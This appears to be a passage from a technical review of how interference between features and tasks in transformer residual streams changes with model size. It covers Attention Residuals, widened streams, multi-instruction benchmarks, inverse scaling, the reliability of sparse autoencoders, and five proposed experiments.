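Dilution can happen even if the model is doing only one task, and it depends on the number of layers rather than the number of tasks. Unlike interference, it shrinks a readout's signal and cross-talk by the same factor. Suppose a readout contains a signal of 1 and cross-talk of 0.1, and later layers double the stream's length by writing in directions perpendicular to the readout. After rescaling, the signal is 0.5 and the cross-talk is 0.05, so the signal-to-interference ratio has not changed. The next layer could recover the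 original values by doubling its weights, although this works less well if the stream's length varies from token to token. Interference gets worse only if the later layers' outputs overlap with the readout.

Attention Residuals, which the developers of the Kimi models introduced in 2026, are a remedy for dilution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the idea as replacing the plain sum with attention over earlier layers' outputs. In the full version, which *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, the input to layer $\ell$ is

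$$\sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{\ell,i}\,o_i,\qquad \alpha_{\ell,i}=\frac{\exp(q_\ell\cdot\hat o_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1}\exp(q_\ell\cdot\hat o_j)}$$

where $o_0$ is the token's initial vector, $o_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $\hat o_i$ is the same output rescaled to a standard size. The vector $q_\ell$, which the model learns for each layer, determines which outputs get the most weight. The weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ always add up to 1, so the input doesn't keep growing with depth, and a late layer can give most of the weight to an early output. In an ordinary stream, every weight is 1.

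Storing every output takes a lot of memory. A version that uses less memory adds up the outputs within each block of consecutive layers and assigns one weight to each block. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight layers, counting each attention part and each mixture-of-experts part as one layer.

Two groups compared Attention Residuals with widened streams and found almost no difference in loss. In 28-layer models from the Qwen team, an ordinary stream reached a loss of 1.789, while full Attention Residuals and the four-stream Gated Residual both reached 1.762. In Li and colleagues' 430-million-parameter models, full Attention Residuals and eight streams with a shared read and write both reached 2.032.

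### More room or better access

The mathematics explains why the two designs can be so close. Li and colleagues show that a layer in a widened stream also receives a weighted sum of earlier outputs. Without mixing, the weight of output $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\alpha_{\ell,i}=a_\ell\cdot b_i$$

the dot product of layer $\ell$'s read weights and layer $i$'s write weights. With a single stream, all layers have to weight the earlier outputs in the same proportions. Additional streams allow more varied patterns, so a wide stream gives layers better access to earlier results as well as more room. *Virtual Width Networks* interprets the extra width in this way too, as a memory that could hold the last eight layers' outputs in full, or 64 of them compressed to an eighth of their size.

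Better access can reduce interference, because a layer that gives an earlier output less weight also gets less cross-talk from it. But the weight applies to the whole output of a layer or, in Li and colleagues' design, of one group of neurons. If a layer writes features for two unrelated tasks, both reach later layers with the same weight. These designs therefore separate layers better than they separate tasks. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) takes a step toward separating tasks by training different streams on different objectives.

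Measurements of what the streams carry also suggest that widening helps by giving later layers better access to earlier outputs. The Qwen researchers traced how much of each layer's input came from each earlier layer, in a 20-layer model with Gated Residual and in an otherwise identical one-stream model. The extra width mostly strengthened a few specific paths. For example, the output of the first layer's attention-like part made up 2% of the input to attention at layer 15 in the ordinary model and 14% in the widened one. One of the widened model's four streams preserved early outputs across many layers, while the other three mainly carried results between nearby layers. All five widened models they checked had exactly one such long-range stream.

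Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measured how much the predictions changed. Restoring one of the two undid between 58% and 84% of the change on average, depending on the streams.

If the two streams in a pair carried unrelated information and their effects added up, the two recovery percentages would total about 100. For every pair, they total between 138 and 155, so the streams are partly redundant. We might expect less redundancy if the model were very short of room. But some redundancy is unavoidable because each layer writes scaled copies of the same vector to every stream. These results also come from a single, fairly weak model.

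The gains might also come from easier optimization. When the Qwen team trained models at four times the best learning rate, the older architecture's loss spiked frequently, while the new one's stayed stable. The gate that controls reading was a key reason. But adding a similar gate to an ordinary stream lowered the loss by only 0.002, so the gate alone can't explain the gains. If a wider stream only sped up learning, we would expect its advantage to shrink during training, but in the ByteDance model it grew.

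Pretraining results may also not show the full value of the extra streams. The Qwen team limited each layer to the two streams with the highest gate values. This hardly affected loss or benchmark scores during pretraining, but quality clearly dropped after post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

None of these comparisons changes the residual stream's total width while keeping the way layers read from and write to it the same. *Frac-Connections* (2025) is a useful control because it divides the existing stream into parts with their own read and write weights instead of adding new streams. If four full-width streams clearly beat one stream divided into four, with the same rules for reading and writing, the extra width would be the more likely cause of the improvement.

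## Several tasks in one prompt, and tasks on which larger models do worse

According to the mathematics of superposition, interference depends mainly on how many features and circuits are active at once. Giving a model several tasks in one prompt can raise that number directly. If interference between tasks hurts performance, the model should do each task worse than when it is given that task alone. If the pessimistic claim is right and this harm grows with model size, the drop should be bigger in larger models.

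### The theory of multitasking

Cognitive scientists first studied this problem in people. Some early theorists blamed a central processor with limited capacity, whereas Feng and colleagues blamed shared internal representations. Petri, Musslick and six coauthors turned the latter idea into a mathematical theory, and the final version appeared in *Nature Physics* in 2021.

In this theory, a task connects one kind of input to one kind of response. If the word "red" is printed in green ink, naming the ink connects color to speech, and reading the word connects text to speech. The two tasks conflict because both need speech. Tasks that share neither an input nor a response can also conflict through a third task. For example, someone might name the ink aloud while pressing a button that matches the word. Seeing the word also triggers the habit of reading it aloud, which conflicts with naming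 the ink.

If we draw each task as a point and join every two conflicting tasks with a line, the size of the largest set of points with no lines between them is the maximum number of tasks the network can do at once without interference. Researchers trained 400 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, and tasks that used the same input shared a representation. Accuracy dropped once the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the predicted maximum.

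Networks share representations because it helps them learn. A network that has learned to recognize colors for one task can use that ability for another, so it needs less training and generalizes better. Separate representations would let a network do more tasks at once but would take longer to learn.

The maximum number of parallel tasks grows in proportion to network size, but only for the best possible choice of tasks. If a fraction $q$ of all pairs conflict, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen tasks are all compatible is roughly

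$$(1-q)^{n(n-1)/2}$$

With $q=0.2$, this is 80% for two tasks, 11% for five and 0.004% for ten. If only complete success counts, the expected number of completed tasks peaks at 1.6, when the network attempts two. The formula does not include the network's size. If partial success also counts, the expected number keeps rising as the network attempts more tasks, but more and more slowly, and again regardless of size. The number of pairs matters here, as in the pessimistic argument, but the pairs are of tasks the network attempts together rather than tasks it knows.

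The result also depends on $q$ staying the same as the network grows. If each task instead conflicted with a fixed number of others, $q$ would fall as the network learned more tasks. By the same formula, the best number to attempt would then grow as the square root of the number of known tasks. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2016) proved that multitasking capacity trades off against the average number of connections in any architecture of this kind, though networks with random-like connections can still multitask well.

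### What carries over to a transformer

A transformer also reuses representations across tasks. It produces one token at a time, so two tasks that require different next tokens conflict directly. Petri and Musslick add that each extra layer is another place where the paths of two tasks can cross, which would also apply to a deep transformer.

The theory's other assumptions fit transformers less well. In the theory, two tasks either conflict or don't, but overlaps in a residual stream can be small enough to do no harm. A transformer can also write one answer after another instead of doing everything at once, using attention to pick out the relevant part of the prompt each time.

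The assumption that $q$ stays fixed is the most doubtful, because random directions overlap less in a wider stream, and Han and colleagues found that different kinds of reasoning were more separate in the more capable models.

### Several tasks from one set of examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of several tasks in random order and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer. In one prompt, the examples were addition problems, some answered in digits and others in English, French or Spanish words. For 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. These add up to almost 1, so the model had worked out all four answers in parallel.

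In Llama-3 8B, a prompt that mixed tasks produced an internal vector between the vectors for the separate tasks. When the researchers inserted a blend of two task vectors, the model again split its probability between the two tasks' answers, but it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a mixed prompt. A simple blend therefore explains only part of how the model combines tasks.

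Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed examples of six operations on a two-digit number, such as doubling and squaring. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. Larger models generally scored higher, and their output probabilities matched the mix of examples in the prompt more closely. Every model saw the same number of examples, so prompt length can't explain the trend. The trend is only weak evidence against the pessimistic claim, because larger models are probably also better at squaring a number when that is the only task.

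The model also can't output all the answers it has computed. After it produces the first token, it usually continues with only one task.

### Many instructions at once

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them.

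These results soon became outdated. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) repeats the test with newer models, which included all 500 words. When the company, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, lengthened the list to 5,000 words, GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half of a 2,000-word list. Some failures had little to do with interference. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish such a long report, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its whole output budget on reasoning. The new models differ from the old ones in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling. Still, a roughly tenfold improvement in a year is probably too fast to come from wider residual streams alone.

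In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow, such as forbidden words and paragraph counts. With 80 or more rules, no model followed all of them in any response. This measure is harsh because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, with independent failures, would follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its responses, even if no rule interfered with any other.

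Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tried to separate this accumulation of failures from interference. The study tested 15 models on 1 to 12 constraints at a time and used simple programs to check each one. For $n$ constraints, the average success rate per constraint was about

$$0.72\times 0.922^{\,n-1}$$

Compliance fell from 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight, and the models met all eight in 5.7% of responses. Failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs of constraints. Vasileva concludes that the decline comes from accumulated failures rather than interference between pairs.

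This rules out strong conflicts between most pairs, but it doesn't explain why the success rate for each constraint falls. If the constraints had no effect on each other, the rate would stay at 72%. Diffuse interference, in which each constraint adds a little noise to all the others, could produce this pattern. So could having to spread attention over a longer list, or the difficulty of writing a text that meets more requirements. For example, avoiding the letter "e" is harder if every word must also be short.

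Vasileva's results include two Llama 3.1 models that differ mainly in size. Averaged over all the tests, the 70-billion-parameter model met 44.6% of individual constraints, and it met every constraint in 11.6% of its responses. The 405-billion-parameter model, nearly six times as large, did only slightly better, at 46.4% and 12.4%.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) also finds that conflicts between pairs of instructions explain little of the overall drop. The table shows the share of instructions that each of three models followed while solving math problems.

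| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 85% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 81% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% | 84% | 32% | 21% |

On a separate advice task, GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts between pairs of instructions, although its overall performance fell the most. In all three models, the strongest conflicts involved a requirement to answer in JSON, a structured data format, presumably because many other formatting rules are hard to follow inside it. GPT-5-mini did as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding problems, so its steep drop in math doesn't reflect one fixed limit on how many instructions it can handle.

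When a model loses its place in a text, the resulting errors can also look like interference. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), GPT-4o mini had to make replacements in numbered lines of text. In 34% of requests it skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early, and every replacement after that point counted as a failure.

### Outdated information in the prompt

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether old information in a prompt interferes with newer information. The prompts list values for 46 categories, such as tools and visual art, and replace each value up to 400 times. The model must then give the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and for many models it approached zero. The models often gave an older value from the right category, and at high loads they also gave values that had never appeared.

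More updates also make the prompt longer, so in a second experiment Wang and Sun kept the prompt's length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but got fewer than 5% right with 46, so length alone can't explain its errors. However, the number of outdated values also stayed the same, so this experiment measures the effect of reporting more categories at once rather than the effect of outdated values.

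Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped, but adding a fake exchange that made the earlier updates look like a finished task helped much more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The correct values were in the prompt all along, so many errors came from selecting the wrong value rather than losing the right one.

Attention could cause such errors even without overlapping features. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that standard attention has no mechanism for selectively suppressing outdated entries. Suppose the latest value has an attention score 4 points higher than each of $n$ outdated ones. Its share of the attention is then

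$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+n}$$

This share is 96% with 2 outdated values, 53% with 49, and 15% with 299. Over the middle of its range, it falls almost linearly with the logarithm of $n$, much as accuracy did in the experiment. Cross-talk could lower the share further by narrowing the gap between the scores, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the drop comes from cross-talk or from the number of outdated values.

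In Wang and Sun's size comparison of 30 models, larger models resisted interference better, while maximum prompt length made no significant difference. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) repeated the test on 39 models and also asked for the first value in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in scores on first values, but only a statistically insignificant 6% on latest values.

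Chattaraj and Raj suggest that larger models can fit more directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which helps preserve the first values. They acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. They also had to estimate the sizes of closed models, and they list GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each.

The sizes of the Llama 3.1 models are public. The researchers scored each model across all the tests, with a maximum of about 188.

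| Llama 3.1 parameters | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 128 | 57 |
| 70 billion | 135 | 87 |
| 405 billion | 142 | 57 |

The pessimistic claim would predict the drop in the last column, but a single model can't establish a trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170, so a capable model doesn't have to show a large gap between the two scores. The competing values in this test also belong to the same category, so the test mainly measures how well models distinguish similar items, whereas the pessimistic claim is about unrelated tasks.

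### When larger models do worse on a single task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe its 99 submissions and 11 winners in *Inverse Scaling*. They compared models by training compute, which depends on both parameter count and the amount of training data. They proposed four causes of the worse performance. The table gives an example of each, along with the later result from GPT-4.

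| Proposed cause | Example | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | End a famous quotation with a different word | Worse than chance |
| The model imitates mistakes in its training data | Judge a valid argument that people often get wrong | Nearly perfect |
| The model does an easier, similar task | Choose new information that would help answer a question | Good |
| Examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which good bets always won | Perfect |

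*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As the models grew, performance fell steadily on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved steadily on one. With one solved example in the prompt, performance no longer declined steadily on those four, but the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

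Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn to do the easier, distracting task, while larger ones learn to ignore it. Performance can also improve with size and then decline. One prize task asks a model to repeat text that contains a new instruction, without obeying it. Models got better at this as they grew, then worse as they became more likely to follow the new instruction.

None of the four proposed causes is interference between unrelated tasks. The distracting task comes closest, because it competes with the real one for the same answer. But the two tasks are similar, and the model does the wrong one well instead of making random errors on the right one. Random cross-talk from many unrelated features should push answers toward chance, whereas larger models often fell well below chance on these tasks. On the logic task, accuracy in most model families fell from nearly 100%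 to nearly 0% as models grew. The correct answer was always "yes", so the smaller models may have done well simply because they tended to give that answer. A lack of room in the residual stream is also an unlikely cause, because a single example improved performance without making the stream wider.

McKenzie and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study by Misra and colleagues that is somewhat closer to interference. Models had to infer that an animal has the properties of its group, and larger models did worse when distracting statements came in between. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward recent text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) interprets the prize results more generally as larger models using their extra capacity for counterproductive shortcuts, such as relying on misleading cues.

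More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 standard benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. The researchers selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, which probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Requiring short answers reversed the ranking, so the larger models could solve many of these problems but went wrong when they gave longer answers.

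## Measurements that would decide the question

Most of the evidence on interference comes from experiments designed to answer other questions. Five experiments designed to study interference itself could settle much of what is still open. In each one, interference should do more damage relative to the useful signal as models grow if the pessimistic claim is right, and the same or less if the opposing view is right.

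### Comparing models of different sizes

Existing models are poorly suited to these tests because developers usually increase width, depth and training data together. A difference between a small model and a large one could therefore come from any of the three. It would be cleaner to train a new family of models with the same tokenizer and training text, varying width at a fixed depth and then depth at a fixed width.

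Any choice of training length biases the comparison between model sizes. Training every size on the same text leaves the small models closer to their limits, while increasing the text with model size means the larger models are also trained on more tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* distinguishes loss that a small model could recover with more text from loss that it could never recover. With its exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the reducible loss by 54% if data grows in the compute-optimal proportion, and by 65% if data is unlimited. A lack of room in the stream should show up in the unlimited-data comparison, so each model should ideally train until its loss has nearly stopped falling.

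Differences in measuring tools can also distort comparisons between models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts features that respond to only one token. They make up 1.48% of the features in GPT-2-Small, 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The share falls as model size increases, but GPT-2 and Gemma have different tokenizers and training data, and a different family of autoencoders finds almost no such features in Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Only the two Gemma models allow a fair comparison, and two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

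### Test 1: the same readouts at every size

The quantities here are the signal-to-interference ratio for a fixed set of features, and the number of features active on the same token, $k$.

A researcher could choose several hundred properties that people can label in text, such as "written in French" or "part of a legal contract", ranging from common to rare. For each property and each model, the researcher would fit a linear readout at the same relative depth, then measure on new text how much of the readout's variance comes from the property and how much from everything else. Labels are safer here than features extracted by sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models trained on records of chess games, where the true state of the board is known, in which sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 at recovering properties of the board and linear readouts fitted to labels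 scored 0.98.

The $k/m$ rule gives a prediction to compare with the results. If the width grows from 1,024 to 4,096 while $k$ rises from 50 to 100, the cross-talk halves, but if $k$ rises to 400, it doubles. The pessimistic claim therefore predicts that $k$ grows faster than the width and that readouts of familiar features get noisier, while the opposing view predicts that these readouts stay as clean or get cleaner.

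Experiments need to report results for common and rare features separately, because in the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, a more frequent feature takes up more dimensions and receives less cross-talk. The experiments must also count features that a small model has dropped as failures.

The test could mislead because variance is an imperfect guide to what the model uses. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment that split each concept's vector into a small component, with a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping in another concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead. Much of the cross-talk a researcher measures may therefore lie in directions with little influence on the output.

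### How far to trust extracted features

Researchers need sparse autoencoders or similar tools to determine $k$. They cannot determine it from labels, because nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how reliable these tools are is mixed.

The number of active features, $k$, is a training setting, and *Sparse but Wrong* finds that most commonly used autoencoders set it too low, which makes them blend correlated features. The paper also proposes a method for finding the right setting. The method works on artificial data, and in language models it gives the same setting at which small groups of features best detect known concepts. Repeating this search at every model size would let researchers estimate $k$ instead of choosing it.

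The size of the dictionary does not show the number of features either. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, the data contained two features, but a dictionary of 1,000 directions scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. Larger dictionaries also show more absorption, where the direction for a general concept, such as words beginning with S, fails to activate because the direction for a more specific one, such as the word "short", activates instead. Both effects could change the apparent $k$ without any change in the language model.

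An autoencoder can score well without finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. On real language models, autoencoders with partly frozen random parameters scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. But the result depends on the test. An autoencoder with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones on a task that required controlling a known circuit in GPT-2-Small.

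A dictionary also leaves some of the activation unexplained. A fit for Gemma 2 9B that Shi and colleagues cite implies that a dictionary of 16,000 directions leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and a dictionary of a million leaves 22%. Extrapolated to an infinitely large dictionary, the fit still leaves 19%. If the unexplained part contains features, $k$ is too low, by an amount that may differ between model sizes.

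*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) identifies a problem that directly affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, often at the first token. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, so an autoencoder can score very well just by reproducing that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

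The dominant direction's share of the variance also varies within a model family, from 93.4% in Pythia-160M to 96.4% in Pythia-1.4B. Suppose an autoencoder left 20% of the remaining variance unexplained in both models. By the usual score, the unexplained variance would be 1.3% in the smaller model and 0.7% in the larger one. This improvement would come from the dominant direction's larger share, not from better recovery of the features.

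The same direction makes features less reproducible. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 from different random starting points, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run. Across the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of top features recurred. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised this to between 73% and 99.5%. Even with this correction, only 44% to 68% of all features in the dictionary recurred.

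Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, and an average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they covered much the same part of the residual stream in every run. This result and the finding that the most important features are the least reproducible can both be true, because the features that split the dominant direction among them are only about 1% of a dictionary and would hardly affect the large random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues compared.

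Results for vision models vary more. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) checks whether features carry over to autoencoders trained from four other random seeds. Of 640 sampled features, 50 carried over in one setting, 211 in another and 368 in a third.

A different decoder may help. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) searches for the best combination of feature values for each input, instead of computing them all in one pass. This is similar to the sparse search that needs less width in theory. The method's directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average for six types of autoencoder, and its feature values were 35.9% more consistent. It also recovered artificial features almost perfectly. Consistency on a real model is weaker evidence, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

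All this makes an absolute count of active features hard to believe. The ratio of counts between two model sizes is more credible if the same recipe produced both counts, several runs agree, and the recipe recovers the right ratio when researchers plant a known number of features in artificial data. Shi and colleagues found no report of how many features per dimension one decoder can recover to a stated accuracy in any trained network.

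### Test 2: the harm from useless connections

A test of whether interference does harm has to measure the loss, because even a perfect list of features and their overlaps would not show how much harm the overlaps do. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence, from a small set of features with human ratings, that language models use overlap to represent how concepts are related. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their interference reinforces the signal.

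*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured how helpful connections were in a one-layer model of width 256 by removing them. The total harm from harmful connections was about 8% of the total benefit from helpful ones. The next step is to repeat the measurement in one-layer models with widths from 128 to 1,024, trained on the same text until their loss levels off. This ratio should rise above 8% as the width grows if the pessimistic claim is right, and stay level or fall if the opposing view is right.

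The sampling would have to improve. A connection usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the average effects in their sample. They sampled 7,765 connections at random, and about 190 of them (2.4%) provided 90% of the benefit. With so few, a modest change in the ratio could be due to chance. Sampling the most effective connections more heavily, and correcting for this afterwards, would reduce the noise.

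The transcoder that supplies the features could also distort the comparison. It reproduces the MLP imperfectly, and the analysis adds back the missing part without measuring how much it helps or hurts. If that part changes in size with width, the ratio may change too.

Some harmful connections could result from too little training. To check, researchers could train a control model with a separate parameter for every connection, so that no connections share dimensions. Any harmful connections in the control would come from something other than interference. This is practical for a one-layer model with a few hundred million connections, but Turner and colleagues warn that their measurements don't scale easily to frontier models.

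### Test 3: one task among a growing number

This test measures the loss on one fixed task while the number of unrelated tasks in training grows. The injected-task training in OLMo models is a good starting point, because its artificial tasks are unrelated to ordinary text. Researchers could keep one such task unchanged and add 10, 100 or 1,000 others, each with its own tokens and rules, in models of several widths. The fixed task would always get the same number of examples, with the same spacing. In a control run, ordinary text would replace the added tasks to keep the total length of training the same.

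The following formula and its numbers are this reference's own illustration, not a fit to data. Let $N$ be the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tasks, and suppose the loss on the fixed task is

$$L=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,T^{\beta}}{N^{\gamma}}$$

The second term is the ordinary benefit of size and the third is interference. If the number of tasks grows with the model as $T=N^{\tau}$, the interference term becomes

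$$B\,N^{\tau\beta-\gamma}$$

which grows only if $\tau\beta$ is greater than $\gamma$.

The $k/m$ rule would give $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.4$ if the number of active features rose in proportion to the number of tasks and width rose as the 0.4 power of the parameter count. With these values, if the number of tasks stays fixed ($\tau=0$), a hundredfold increase in parameters cuts interference to 16% of its original value. If $\tau=0.5$, the same increase brings ten times as many tasks, and interference rises by 58%.

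Even if interference grows with model size, performance need not suffer, because the other effects of size may reduce the loss by more. Suppose the part of the loss that normally shrinks with size starts at 1 nat and falls with $\alpha=0.35$, the exponent for the Chinchilla models, while interference starts at 0.1 nats. After a hundredfold increase in parameters, the first part would have fallen by 0.80 nats and interference would have risen by only 0.06. Total loss would keep falling until the model was about 2,700 times its original size, then start to rise.

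In a middle case, with $\tau=0.3$, interference shrinks as the model grows, but more slowly than the other term. It therefore makes up a growing share of the remaining loss, though it never makes a larger model worse.

The strong form of the pessimistic claim therefore holds only if $\tau\beta>\gamma$, and the opposing view holds only if $\tau\beta<\gamma$. The experiment can estimate $\beta$ and $\gamma$. It can't estimate $\tau$, which is how fast the number of tasks actually grows with model size, because that depends on the training data. $\tau$ needs a separate estimate.

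Longpre and colleagues ran multilingual experiments close to this design, with languages as the tasks, but their formula has no separate exponent $\gamma$ for interference.

*Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of tasks and the model size for transformers that control simulated robots and other moving bodies. The table gives average scores for one of the paper's standard models; higher is better.

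| Tasks | 1.47 million parameters | 173 million parameters | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.4 | 88.2 | 5.8 |
| 80 | 65.1 | 75.7 | 10.6 |
| 160 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 10.2 |

Going from 10 tasks to 160 lowered the small model's score by 21 points and the large model's by 16.5. The large model's smaller drop is not very encouraging, though, because scores hardly improved beyond 20 million parameters. This plateau appeared at every number of tasks, including 10, so adding tasks is not the obvious cause. However, Kong and colleagues got better scores by giving small groups of tasks their own parameters and training each group separately, which suggests that sharing parameters was part of the problem. The set of tasks also changed with the number of tasks, so these scores don't show how performance on any single task changed.

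A floor effect could easily spoil this test. A small model that has barely learned the fixed task can't get much worse at it, so interference would seem to increase with model size. The comparison should include only models that can learn the fixed task when trained on it alone. The added tasks might also be related to the fixed one and improve performance on it. Brief extra training on the fixed task, like that used by Ding and colleagues for mathematics, would help distinguish gradient interference from a lack of capacity.

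### Test 4: more room for more tasks

Widened streams, such as those with hyper-connections, lower the loss, but they also give layers better access to earlier results. An experiment could help separate this effect from reduced interference by measuring how much widening the stream lowers the loss on a fixed task, first with few other tasks in training and then with many.

Suppose that widening the residual stream lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.97 when the model trains on 10 tasks, and from 1.20 to 1.10 when it trains on 1,000. Better access to earlier layers should help about equally in both cases, so it could account for 0.03 of the 0.10 reduction with 1,000 tasks. The other 0.07 would be evidence of crowding. If the pessimistic claim is right, this extra benefit should exist and should grow, relative to the benefit of ordinary growth, in models with bigger layers and correspondingly more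 tasks. If crowding is unimportant, widening should help equally with 10 tasks and with 1,000.

The layers and their rules for reading from and writing to the stream must stay the same. A model with a divided stream, as in *Frac-Connections*, and one with Attention Residuals could serve as controls, because both improve access without widening the stream. If the benefit of these controls also grew as tasks were added, better access would be the more likely explanation.

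A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the crowding might remain where each layer reads the stream. The test should therefore include a version in which separate groups of neurons read different combinations of streams.

### Test 5: two tasks on the same tokens

Experiments that put many instructions in one prompt don't separate interference from the effects of longer prompts, conflicting outputs and accumulated failures. A more careful experiment would compare how well a model does two tasks when both need the same tokens and when they need different tokens.

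For example, a prompt could contain 40 short sentences, each mentioning a city and expressing an opinion. One task is to count the cities in Europe, and the other is to count the favorable opinions. In the overlapping version, both tasks apply to the same 20 sentences, and the other 20 are filler. In the separate version, one task applies to the first 20 sentences and the other to the last 20. Both versions have the same length, instructions and amount of relevant material per task. The instructions come first so that the model can prepare for both tasks as it reads. The prompt ends by asking for only one answer, so the two answers never compete for the same output token.

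The relevant measurement is the difference in loss on the correct answer between the two versions. If interference between active features hurts performance, loss should be higher on the overlapping version. This gap should also widen in larger models of the same family if the pessimistic claim is right, and stay level or narrow if the opposing view is right.

The difficulty of the tasks has to be set for each model size, because large models might otherwise get nearly every answer right in both versions, which would hide any gap. The models must also answer without writing out their reasoning, since otherwise they could do one task after the other.

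The most serious problem is that a transformer can delay both tasks until it reaches the question. It might store only the words as it reads, then use attention to retrieve what it needs for the question asked. The two tasks would then never be active on the same token, so a gap of zero would not show whether they interfere. Researchers could test whether the stream at each sentence already contains both judgments, and whether changing one of them there changes the answer.
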